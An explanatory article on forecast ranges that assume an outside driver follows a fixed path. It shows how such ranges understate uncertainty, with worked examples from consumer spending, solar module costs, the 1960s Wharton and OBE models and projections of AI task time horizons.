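# Forecast ranges that assume an outside trend continues: what they leave out and how to correct them

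## What it means for a forecast range to be conditional

A forecast range, or prediction interval, is a pair of limits between which a future value should fall with a stated probability. Calculating it very often requires a quantity that the forecasting model does not predict. A forecast of electricity demand depends on future temperatures, a forecast of consumer spending depends on future incomes, and a forecast of AI capabilities depends on the computing power developers will have. Forecasters commonly assume one future course for the outside quantity and calculate the range around the resulting forecast. The range is then conditional, meaning that its stated probability holds if the outside quantity follows the assumed course and may not hold otherwise.

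Suppose an analyst writing in late 2026 wants to forecast the longest software task that AI systems will be able to complete on their own at the end of 2030. She assumes that the computing power used to train them will keep growing at its present rate, which she estimates at fourfold a year, and arrives at a 90% range of two working months to four working years. If her model is right, the answer will fall within this range in 90% of the futures in which computing power does grow fourfold a year. The range does not apply to futures in which a chip shortage or a fall in investment slows that growth.

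Now suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that computing power stays close to the course she assumed. The probability that it does so and the outcome also lands in her range is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the range contained half of the outcomes in the other futures, the overall probability of the outcome landing in it would be 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it contained none of them, the overall probability would stay at 0.54. The overall probability would be 90% only if the range were as likely to contain the outcome when the assumption fails as when it holds, and she has no particular reason to expect that.

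In this example, computing power is the *driver*, a quantity from outside the model whose future values the projection needs. (Textbooks also call it a predictor, an explanatory variable or an exogenous variable.) Fourfold growth per year is the *assumed path*, the single course the projection assumes the driver will follow. Two months to four years is a *conditional range*, a probability range for the outcome that holds only if the driver follows the assumed path. A *full range* also includes uncertainty about the driver. The two ranges are about the same if the driver's future is nearly certain or the outcome hardly depends on it, but neither is true of computing power and AI.

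Projections and forecasts differ in a similar way. A projection is what follows from a set of assumptions, and a forecast is what its author expects to happen. The analyst's projection could be logically sound and still not come true. *Scenario forecasting*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, likewise notes that each scenario may have a low probability of occurring. Readers go wrong when they use a projection's range as a forecast.

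### Where forecast errors come from

A forecast of this kind can miss for five reasons. The table lists them for the 2030 example and shows which ones standard software normally accounts for. It does this separately for models that extrapolate a single series from its own past and for regression models, which predict an outcome from one or more drivers.

| Source of error | In the 2030 example | Single-series software | Regression software |
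|---|---|---|---|
| Chance fluctuation | Individual AI systems land above or below the trend | Counts it | Counts it |
| Estimated parameters | The slope between computing power and task length comes from a limited number of past systems | Usually omits it | Usually counts it |
| Choice of model | The true relation may be a curve where the analyst drew a straight line | Omits it | Omits it |
| The driver's future | Computing power may grow faster or slower than fourfold a year | Has no driver | Omits it |
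| Change in the relation | A given increase in computing power may come to buy more or less capability than it used to | Omits it | Omits it |

Published lists differ a little. The statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on his blog *Hyndsight*. He leaves out the driver because he is writing about single-series models. Chatfield (1998) includes the need to forecast outside variables among his five reasons why ranges tend to be too narrow, in *Prediction Intervals*.

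The omissions matter even when the model has no driver. Hyndman reports in Hyndsight that when he and his co-authors tested ranges from exponential smoothing, a common family of methods, against data they had held back, nominal 95% ranges contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), on freerangestats.info, isolates part of the cause with a simulation. The simulation generated 10,000 artificial series from a known process, fitted models to the first 90 observations of each and forecast the last ten. When the software was told which form of model had produced the data, the ranges contained only slightly fewer outcomes than their nominal level. When it had to work out the form itself, they contained noticeably fewer, and the shortfall grew with each further step into the future. This was a generous test, since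 the right family of models was always available and the process never changed.

Real cases can be much worse. Chatfield describes how the statistician David Draper ran ten econometric models, all proposed for predicting the price of oil, on data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of the ten ranges contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is normally the only part an analyst reports. Error in the estimated parameters matters less. It shrinks as the record grows longer, and Chatfield thinks it could be non-trivial mainly for records of fewer than about 50 observations.

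A change in the driver is different from a change in the relation, though the two are easy to confuse. If investment dries up and growth in computing power slows to twofold a year from 2028 onwards, the driver has undergone a *trend break*, a lasting change in its growth rate rather than a one-year fluctuation. The link between computing power and capability may be unchanged. If computing power stays on course but each doubling starts to yield half the improvement it once did, the relation has changed, and the forecast would be wrong even if it had predicted the driver's path perfectly. Both kinds of change are hard to predict. Chatfield cites the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war as events that abruptly changed many economic series, and he calls such points notoriously difficult to predict.

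### The warning in the forecasting literature

Forecasters have long known that ranges built on a scenario treat the future values of the predictors as known in advance, and so leave out any uncertainty about them. Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn about this in the section *Forecasting with regression* of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*.

Their running example relates the quarterly percentage change in US consumer spending to the change in personal income, and the fitted line is 0.55 + 0.28 × income growth. If income grows by its historical average of 0.72%, the line gives spending growth of 0.75%, with a 95% range from −0.45% to 1.94%. The formula for the range accounts for chance scatter around the line and for error in the estimated line, but it treats the 0.72% income growth as known exactly. The range widens when the forecaster enters an income figure far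 from the average because the data give a less precise estimate of the line there, not because the formula allows for uncertainty about income.

A later section of *Forecasting* repeats the warning for a more elaborate class of regression models, using a plainly artificial condition. The example forecasts daily electricity demand for two weeks, starting on 1 January 2015, from a model in which both hot and cold days push demand up. For illustration, the temperature is set to 26 degrees on all fourteen days, so the range around the forecast includes no uncertainty about the weather.

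The same section shows why conditional ranges are attractive. Adding income to a model of consumer spending narrows the forecast range, because income explains some of the past variation. The narrower range is justified if the forecaster knows what income will be. If she has to guess, the range leaves out the uncertainty in her guess. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos add in *Forecasting with regression* that predicting drivers such as income is in many cases harder than predicting the outcome directly without them. Chatfield says that, contrary to many people's intuition, models with drivers need not beat models without them, partly because the outside variables must also be forecast.

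Len Tashman, the editor of the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, explains in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models* (2018) that the standard ranges assume the forecaster knows the drivers' future values or can control them. Where that assumption is unjustified, he writes, the ranges are "erroneously narrow". In his editor's note, he remarked that most books and software had not addressed this pitfall.

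His wording also shows when a conditional range is adequate: when the driver is known in advance or the forecaster controls it. The textbook's forecast of Australian beer production uses only the season and the passage of time, which are known in advance, so its range omits no uncertainty about the drivers. A company that sets its own advertising budget and wants to know what sales will follow controls the driver. The world's supply of computing power meets neither condition, since it isn't known in advance and no forecaster controls it.

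The terms used in software documentation can add to the confusion. *Time Series Regression VII*, a guide from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, uses corporate default rates as its example. It calls a forecast "conditional" when the user supplies the drivers' values and "unconditional" when a second model predicts them. But the function that predicts them sets all future shocks to zero, so it again produces a single path. The guide mentions other functions that generate random paths, but its account of forecast error includes only chance and the estimated parameters, not error in the predicted drivers. A forecast labeled "unconditional" can therefore still have a range that is conditional on the drivers' predicted values.

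Hyndman and Athanasopoulos also describe a way to find out how much of a past forecast's error came from the guess about the driver. An *ex ante* forecast uses only what was known at the time, so it has to include a guess about the driver. An *ex post* forecast uses the driver's actual values, but its model is still fitted only to the earlier data. If only the ex post forecast is accurate, the model was sound and the guess about the driver was wrong.

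### Growth rates, logarithms and doubling times

The drivers in AI projections tend to grow by a roughly constant factor each year. If a quantity starts at *y*₀ and multiplies by *g* every year, then after *t* years it stands at *y*₀ × *g*ᵗ. Such numbers soon become unwieldy, so analysts work with logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number: the logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3. Each whole step is an *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the growth formula becomes a straight line:

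log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* × log *g*

The slope, log *g*, is the number of orders of magnitude gained each year. The doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by that slope, since 0.301 is the logarithm of 2.

| Growth factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Total growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months | 16-fold |
| 3.3 | 0.52 | 7.0 months | 119-fold |
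| 3.5 | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 150-fold |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 256-fold |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 10,000-fold |
| 14 | 1.15 | 3.2 months | 38,416-fold |

"Half the growth rate" means half the slope on a logarithmic scale, so half of fourfold a year is twofold a year. Over any period, the halved rate multiplies the starting amount by the square root of the full rate's multiple. Over four years, for example, growth is 16-fold instead of 256-fold.

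Chatfield notes that a 95% range calculated for the logarithm of a quantity is still a 95% range after conversion back to ordinary units, though it becomes lopsided. For example, a range of half an order of magnitude either side of 100 runs from about 32 to about 316, so the upper limit is about three times as far from 100 as the lower limit. If errors follow the normal bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 95% range extends 1.96.

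### The quantities in AI projections

In projections of AI progress, *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. *Algorithmic progress* is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic progress is 3.5 a year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. In base-10 logarithms, the two rates add (0.602 + 0.544 = 1.146).

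The fourth quantity, the *time horizon*, is usually the outcome. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave a figure of roughly four months. Over four years the difference becomes large, because doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by a little under 120, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 4,096.

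*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon as depending on compute and algorithms, with better algorithms coming from experiments that also use compute. In this model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. This result is itself conditional on there being no "software-only singularity", a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more hardware. The note describes this exclusion as contestable.

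The model gives a sense of what the imaginary analyst's range omits. Her 90% range runs from two months to four years, with a midpoint of about ten months on a logarithmic scale. If she assumed a seven-month doubling time, she expected the time horizon to grow nearly 120-fold over the four years of the forecast. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, the doubling time rises to fourteen months and the time horizon grows about 11-fold. Her central estimate then falls from ten months to a little under one month, which is below the bottom of her range.

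## How much uncertainty a fixed path leaves out

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much uncertainty a conditional range omits. Variance is a measure of spread: it is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If *Y* is the outcome and *X* is the driver's future path, the law is

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*])

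Here E stands for an average over all possible futures, and the vertical bar means "given". Var(*Y* | *X*) is the variance that remains when the driver follows one particular path. Its average over all the paths the driver might take, E[Var(*Y* | *X*)], is the *within-path variance*. E[*Y* | *X*] is the centre of the forecast on a particular path, and Var(E[*Y* | *X*]), the *between-path variance*, measures how much that centre varies from path to path.

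A conditional range reflects only the variance on the assumed path. If that variance is about the same on every path, the range covers the within-path variance but leaves out the between-path variance.

The law follows from splitting the difference between the outcome and its overall mean into two parts: the difference between the outcome and the centre for the path the driver took, and the difference between that centre and the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives two squares and a cross product. On any given path, the outcomes' deviations from their centre average zero, so the cross product also averages zero and only the squares remain.

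The analyst with the 2030 forecast can use the law to calculate what her range omits. Her 90% range of two months to four years is 1.38 orders of magnitude wide, so its standard deviation is 0.42 and its variance is 0.18. She gave computing power a 40% chance of leaving her assumed path. Suppose that in all those futures it grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, and that outcomes vary just as much around their centre. That centre is 1.03 orders of magnitude lower, the drop from ten months to a little under one month calculated earlier. With two possible centres, the between-path variance is the product of their probabilities and the squared distance between them: 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.03² = 0.25. The total variance is therefore 0.43, and her range reflects about two fifths of it.

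Under these assumptions, her range has a 62% chance of containing the outcome, not 90%. A 90% range that allows for both paths computing power could take would run from a little over one working week to about three years. Its upper limit is lower than hers because the only alternative she considered is a slowdown.

A fixed path can leave out anywhere from none to all of a forecast's uncertainty. Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues (1972), in *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models*, give an extreme example, a toy model of gross national product (GNP), GNP = *pX*, in which the forecaster has to supply both *p* and *X* from outside. With the right inputs the model is always exactly correct, so its conditional range has no width, but it is useless for forecasting.

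### One driver and a straight line

The law becomes simpler when the outcome depends on a single driver in a straight line:

*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *e*

The slope *b* is the outcome's sensitivity to the driver, and *e* is chance scatter with variance σ², unrelated to the driver. If *X* is fixed, the variance of *Y* is σ². If *X* varies, the centre *a* + *bX* moves *b* times as far as *X* does, and since variance is measured in squared units, the between-path variance is *b*² times the variance of *X*. The total is

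Var(*Y*) = σ² + *b*² Var(*X*)

Because the contributions add as squares, leaving out the driver's uncertainty makes little difference when it is small compared with the chance scatter, but when it is large it accounts for most of the full range. If the driver's standard deviation is half that of the chance scatter, the full range is only 12% wider than the conditional range. It is 41% wider if the two are equal, and more than twice as wide if the driver's is twice as large.

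In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the slope. Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, presented formulas for the standard error of a regression forecast when the drivers' future values are themselves uncertain, both for a single equation and for a whole system. The version for one driver is short enough to derive here. Take a line through the origin, so that *a* is zero. Let the estimated slope be *b* + *v* and the guessed value of the driver be *X* + *w*, where *v* and *w* are unrelated errors that average zero. The forecast is (*b* + *v*)(*X* + *w*), and subtracting it from the outcome leaves an error of

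*e* − *bw* − *Xv* − *vw*

The variance of this error is

σ² + *b*² Var(*w*) + *X*² Var(*v*) + Var(*v*) Var(*w*)

Standard regression software includes only σ² and *X*² Var(*v*), using the guessed value in place of the true *X*. It omits *b*² Var(*w*) and the product Var(*v*) Var(*w*). The product is small unless both the slope and the driver are poorly known.

The *vw* in the error also makes the forecast error non-normal, because the product of two normally distributed errors is not normally distributed. McCullough showed in *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic* (1996) that this happens even in the most favourable case, when the forecasts of the drivers are jointly normal. The usual multipliers of 1.64 and 1.96 standard deviations are then only approximations, so a range may have the wrong probability even if the forecaster gets the variance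 right. McCullough proposed building the range by bootstrapping, which means repeating the forecast many times on resampled data. In simulations, such ranges contained roughly the stated share of outcomes.

Nearly thirty years after Feldstein's article, Tashman, Bakken and Buzas (2000) wrote that most business-forecasting programs still supplied only the standard formula.

### Solar modules and the experience curve

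Solar panels provide real numbers for the straight-line case. Since Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, researchers have observed that the unit cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is called the *experience curve*, or Wright's law. To predict costs in a given year from this curve, a forecaster needs to know how much the industry will have produced by then, so cumulative production is the driver.

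Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, turned the experience curve into a method for calculating forecast ranges and tested it on 51 products and technologies, from milk and beer to transistors. Their model relates yearly changes:

change in log cost = −*b* × change in log cumulative production + chance scatter

The logarithms are natural, so a change of 0.01 in the logarithm is a change of about 1% in the quantity itself. For solar modules, with 41 years of data, the sensitivity *b* is 0.380, so each doubling of cumulative production goes with a 23% fall in price.

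Lafond and colleagues tested the method with hindcasts, typically fitting the model to six years of data, forecasting up to twenty years ahead, and checking whether the errors were as large as their formulas predicted. The errors were compatible with the model. But every hindcast used the true path of cumulative production, so the test supports the conditional range and provides no evidence about the full one. They also used a fixed path to forecast solar prices up to 2025, assuming that cumulative production would grow every year at its past average rate, 0.318 in logarithms or about 37%. They described this assumption as purely a point of comparison.

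How much does the assumption leave out in a single year? The chance scatter in solar prices has a standard deviation of 0.145, and the yearly growth of cumulative production has one of 0.133. Putting the driver's share back gives

√(0.145² + (0.380 × 0.133)²) = √(0.0210 + 0.0026) = 0.154

So the full yearly spread is only about 6% larger than the conditional one. Lafond and colleagues also fitted a model that uses time alone, which they call Moore's law. It assumes that log cost changes by the same amount every year, apart from random variation, and its yearly spread for solar modules is 0.153. This model doesn't need an assumed production path, because it is estimated from past prices, which already reflect past swings in production.

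The agreement between 0.154 and 0.153 is partly arithmetic, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both figures come from the same price record. A fitted line divides the variation in prices into a part that goes with production and a remainder, and adding the two should give roughly the original variation. The sum would be exact if the remainder were uncorrelated with production growth. Lafond and colleagues force their line through the origin, so the two may be correlated, and for some technologies the figures disagree. The table gives their estimates for five of the 51 technologies, with the combined spread calculated as above.

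| Technology | Sensitivity | Spread of production growth | Chance scatter | Combined spread | Spread in time-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2.591 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Solar modules | 0.380 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| Transistors | 0.849 | 0.122 | 0.226 | 0.249 | 0.240 |
| Titanium sponge | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Laser diodes | 0.270 | 0.633 | 0.227 | 0.284 | 0.202 |

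For titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, production accounts for half of the combined variance, so a range that treated production as known would be much too narrow. For laser diodes, the experience curve fits past costs worse than a constant yearly fall in cost does.

Even when given the true path of production, experience-curve forecasts across all 51 technologies were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time alone. Lafond and colleagues explain that cumulative production smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output, so it tends to grow at a nearly constant rate. If it grew at an exactly constant rate, knowing it would add no information beyond the date.

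A break in the trend has a much larger effect than the fluctuations around a stable trend described so far. If cumulative production keeps growing at 0.318 a year for ten years, the experience curve predicts that the log price of solar modules will fall by 0.380 × 0.318 × 10 = 1.21, which takes the price to about 30% of its starting level. At half that growth rate, the log price falls by 0.60 and the price ends at about 55% of its starting level. Halving the growth rate of cumulative production therefore raises the centre of the log price forecast by 0.60, making the predicted price 1.8 times as high.

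Judging from the yearly fluctuations alone, a shift this large would be very unlikely. If the fluctuations were independent, ten years of them would add a standard deviation of only 0.380 × 0.133 × √10 = 0.16 to the log price, and the chance of production growing at half its usual rate for a decade would be less than one in 10,000. But Lafond and colleagues noted that specialists writing in the academic and professional literature generally expected the growth of solar power to slow, because of its intermittency and the difficulty of storing energy, although some were more optimistic. A calculation from past fluctuations leaves out this disagreement because it assumes the long-run growth rate is known.

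Even so, if production grew at half the assumed rate, the 95% range for the solar price would still contain the outcome with a probability of about 83%, and nearly all the misses would be prices above its upper limit. The simplified formula in the same work gives a standard deviation of about 0.60 for a ten-year forecast, nearly all of it from random shocks that accumulate and persist from year to year. The range therefore runs from 9% to 97% of the starting price, and the new centre of 55% is well inside it. The analyst's range for AI did much worse because its centre moved by two and a half standard deviations, compared with one for the solar forecast.

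The shift of 0.60 also depends on the experience curve holding when production slows. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between cost and cumulative production well established, but not the claim that production causes costs to fall, since lower prices can also increase sales. If that explains part of the correlation, slower production would raise future prices by less than the curve implies.

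### Exceptions to the simple rule

A range that assumes one path for the driver can be wider than the full range. The law of total variance guarantees only that the variance given the driver's path, averaged over all paths, is no larger than the total variance. Suppose a commodity price has a standard deviation of 1 in calm times and 4 in a crisis, with the same centre in both, and the chance of a crisis is 10%. The total variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 2.5, so the full standard deviation is about 1.6. A range that assumes a crisis is therefore much wider than the full range, while one that assumes calm is too narrow because it ignores the extra scatter a crisis would bring, even though the between-path variance is zero.

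Some drivers also add very little uncertainty, because the term *b*² Var(*X*) is small if either factor is small enough. The cost of milk is highly sensitive to cumulative production in the estimates above, but production has grown so steadily that fixing its path leaves out almost no uncertainty. In the textbook model of US consumer spending, the range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.61 percentage points, and the sensitivity to income growth is 0.28. Even if a forecaster's guess of income growth had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the full standard deviation would be √(0.61² + 0.28²) = 0.67, making the range only a tenth wider. With several drivers, the calculation also has to include any tendency for them to move together, which can increase or reduce the total.

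A more serious complication arises when the assumed path differs from the driver's expected course. The range is then in the wrong place as well as too narrow. In the straight-line case, if the forecaster assumes the value *x*₀ for the driver, the average squared error becomes

σ² + *b*² [Var(*X*) + (*x*₀ − E[*X*])²]

The last term is the squared distance between the assumed value and the expected one. In the 2030 example, the analyst's assumed path puts the centre of her range at about ten months. But with a 40% chance of slower growth in computing power, the average outcome on a logarithmic scale is a little under four months. If she widened her range but kept it centred on ten months, she would add probability to very long tasks that she has no reason to expect.

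The same problem can occur when the assumed path is the driver's average course, if the outcome depends on the driver nonlinearly. For example, if a driver either doubles or quadruples each year, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is growth of about 2.8-fold a year. Over four years, that midpoint gives 64-fold growth, but the two possible rates give 16-fold and 256-fold, which average 136-fold. The centre of a forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster means the middle outcome or the average one.

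### Replacing guesses with true values: the Wharton and OBE models

The straight-line formula assumes that errors in the driver are unrelated to the other errors in the forecast. Two models of the US economy from the 1960s provide an unusually detailed test of this assumption. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania ran one, and the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the US Department of Commerce ran the other. Both produced quarterly forecasts up to a year ahead, and both needed outside guesses about drivers such as government spending, tax rates and monetary policy.

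Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error*, reconstructed the Wharton forecasts from the third quarter of 1966 to the third quarter of 1969. For each one, they recovered the exact version of the model, the data available at the time, the guesses about the drivers and the forecasters' manual adjustments. They could then rerun each forecast with the true values of the drivers and everything else unchanged. They did the same for the OBE model, starting with the second quarter of 1967.

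Haitovsky and colleagues separate forecast error into five parts: error in the equation for the variable in question, error from the rest of the model, the forecasters' failure to correct faulty equations, wrong guesses about the drivers, and errors carried over from earlier quarters of the same forecast. In a simple linear model, the parts add up to the total error. The real models were nonlinear, but the parts still nearly added up.

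Replacing the forecasters' guesses with the true values did not, on the whole, improve the forecasts. The published Wharton forecasts were more accurate with the wrong guesses. So were the published OBE forecasts in the early quarters, but the difference largely disappeared further ahead. For the OBE model in general, Haitovsky and colleagues found that average errors with guessed and true values were close, and concluded that wrong guesses did not seem to add any significant net error.

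The forecasters' guesses were not especially accurate. The OBE forecasters missed government spending by an average of $1.2 billion in the first quarter of a forecast and $2.8 billion in the fourth, at a time when GNP was about $850 billion. The guesses also affected the models' predictions. In the forecast of the third quarter of 1966, replacing the Wharton guesses with true values moved predicted GNP by more than $3 billion. But such replacements moved individual forecasts away from the outcome about as often as towards it.

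Adjustments made by hand are part of the explanation. In *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1974), another chapter of the same study, Haitovsky and colleagues describe a forecaster who, midway through a quarter, has a preliminary unemployment figure of 6% for its first month. The model gives 7% for the quarter. The forecaster doesn't believe it and shifts the unemployment equation until the model gives about 6.1%. If the original 7% came from a wrong guess about a driver, the shift cancels the effect of that guess. Anyone who later supplies the driver's true value but keeps the shift corrects the same mistake twice and gets unemployment of around 5%.

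In terms of the straight-line formula, the errors were no longer independent. If *d* is the amount by which the driver differs from its guessed value, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² + *b*² Var(*d*) + 2*b* Cov(*e*, *d*)

where the covariance, Cov(*e*, *d*), measures how far the model's other errors and the driver error move together. If they tend to offset each other, the last term is negative and can cancel the contribution of the driver. The law of total variance still holds for the outcome itself. What fails is the shortcut of adding *b*² Var(*d*) to the model's own error.

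Hand adjustments can't be the whole explanation, because the drivers' true values gave no clear advantage even when Haitovsky and colleagues removed the adjustments or replaced them with mechanical rules. They suspected that the forecasters had chosen some of their guesses about the drivers partly for the forecast those guesses would produce, and Evans and colleagues also thought this plausible. A forecaster knows roughly how much each driver moves the model, and can alter an assumption until the result looks reasonable. The guess then contains information about the economy that the model lacks. For the same reason, Evans and colleagues doubted that rerunning a forecast with true values shows what the forecasters would have published had they known those values, since the forecasters would probably have adjusted the equations differently too.

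Haitovsky and colleagues acknowledged that the result might be due to chance, since it comes from only 13 Wharton forecasts and ten OBE forecasts. None of the forecasts extended more than a year ahead, and the forecasters could revise their assumptions every quarter. A projection that follows a fixed path for a decade lacks the advantages of a short horizon and regular revision.

The Wharton comparison also left out two conspicuous cases in which an assumed path proved wrong. The Wharton forecasters expected Congress to pass an income tax surcharge in late 1967, then expected the surcharge to take effect by April 1968, but it took effect in July. They also included a severe General Motors strike in early 1968 in their official year-end forecast, but it never happened. For the two quarters concerned, Haitovsky and colleagues analysed alternative forecasts without these assumptions, which reduced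 the average year-ahead error of the forecasts with guessed drivers by 19% for GNP and 16% for unemployment.

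## Why the gap grows with the length of the forecast

The Wharton and OBE forecasters looked at most a year ahead, which gives a driver little time to stray from its assumed path. It can stray much further over ten years, so the variance that a conditional range leaves out, *b*² Var(*X*), grows with every year added to the forecast, even if the sensitivity *b* stays the same.

A driver can depart from its assumed trend in three ways. Shocks can push it up or down from year to year, adding variance that grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. The forecaster may have the growth rate slightly wrong because she estimated it from a short record, and the variance from this error grows with the square of that length. Or the trend may break, so that a correctly estimated growth rate no longer applies. A break can add variance even faster, and it tends to make the distribution lopsided.

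### Shocks and errors in the growth rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a short formula that covers both shocks and errors in the growth rate. Let *y*ₜ be the logarithm of a quantity in year *t*. Their starting point is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a chance shock that averages zero, has standard deviation *K* and is unrelated to the shocks of other years. Shocks in this model are permanent because each year's change is added to the previous year's value. After τ more years, the series will have moved by μτ plus the sum of τ new shocks.

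The forecaster doesn't know μ. She estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes, which is simply the total change over the record divided by *m*. If μ̂ is her estimate, she forecasts a movement of μ̂τ, and her error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Variances of unrelated shocks add up, so the future shocks contribute τ*K*². The estimate μ̂ is an average of *m* changes that each have variance *K*², so its own variance is *K*²/*m*. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the contribution of the growth rate τ²*K*²/*m*. The error in μ̂ comes from past shocks and the rest comes from future ones, so the two contributions are unrelated and the total is

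*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when τ = *m*. With ten years of data, the error in the growth rate adds as much variance to a ten-year forecast as all the future shocks combined, and more to longer forecasts. The table gives the variances in units of *K*².

| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from growth-rate error | Total | Standard deviation, in units of *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
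| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 7.7 |

In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *K*. Estimating it multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The increase is 29% with ten yearly changes and 100% with five.

The gap can widen even relative to the conditional range because of the squared term. If the outcome's own scatter also grows in proportion to τ, as it does for solar prices, shocks to the driver stay the same size relative to that scatter, while an error in the driver's growth rate becomes larger relative to it each year.

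Not every trend model's range widens like this. If a forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats each year's deviation as temporary, future shocks barely widen the range because they don't accumulate. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead. The choice of software function also affects the range. According to Hyndsight, the forecasting package for the programming language R has two functions that fit a random walk with drift, but only one includes the error in the estimated drift in its ranges.

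### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical costs. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, hard drives and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the estimated *K* for that technology, so that errors from smooth and erratic series were on the same scale and could be pooled.

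The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size, probably because yearly changes aren't independent. A year of fast improvement tends to follow another, so shocks cancel out less than they would in a pure random walk. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. For long forecasts from long records, this multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

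With θ = 0.63, which makes that multiplier 1.9, predicted and actual errors agreed closely from three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years the predictions were slightly low, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors. Still, a single value might not have fit all 20 forecast lengths, and the errors also had the predicted bell-like distribution. When they estimated θ from the individual cost series instead, the average was only 0.25, and the model with that value failed the same statistical test. They caution that their series are too short to estimate θ well. The larger value may also be making up for other faults in the model, such as the absence of breaks.

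The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the carry-over between years, the same formula gives about 1%.

Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break, and they see several clear examples in their data. They did not model breaks separately, but the hindcast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to keep the method from working.

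That is reasonable for the technologies they tested, but the way they selected those technologies probably favours it. They used each technology's full record to judge whether it had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled was more likely to be excluded. Nuclear electricity, whose costs rose, was among the 13 they excluded. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at more than 11 years ahead, although few series are long enough to test this.

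The evidence is even weaker for drivers that are quantities, such as computing power, because the hindcasts cover only unit costs. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to deviate systematically from exponential growth. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger yearly shocks, so steep trends are not usually smooth.

### How the choice of data window changes the slope

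The formula assumes that one growth rate applied throughout the record. If that is true, the forecaster should use all the data she has, since the error in her estimate shrinks as *m* grows. But if the rate has changed, old data pull her estimate towards a rate that no longer holds. In the hindcasts, errors kept falling as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from four yearly changes to 16, which favours using long records for the technologies they studied.

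AI time horizons show how much can depend on this choice. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and then calculated doubling times from three starting dates.

| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth over two years | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 196 days | 13-fold |
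| 2023 | 165 days | 21-fold | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 104-fold | 89 days | 302-fold |

METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. If the time horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about 160 hours after two years, or a month of full-time work. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 3,600 hours, nearly two years of full-time work.

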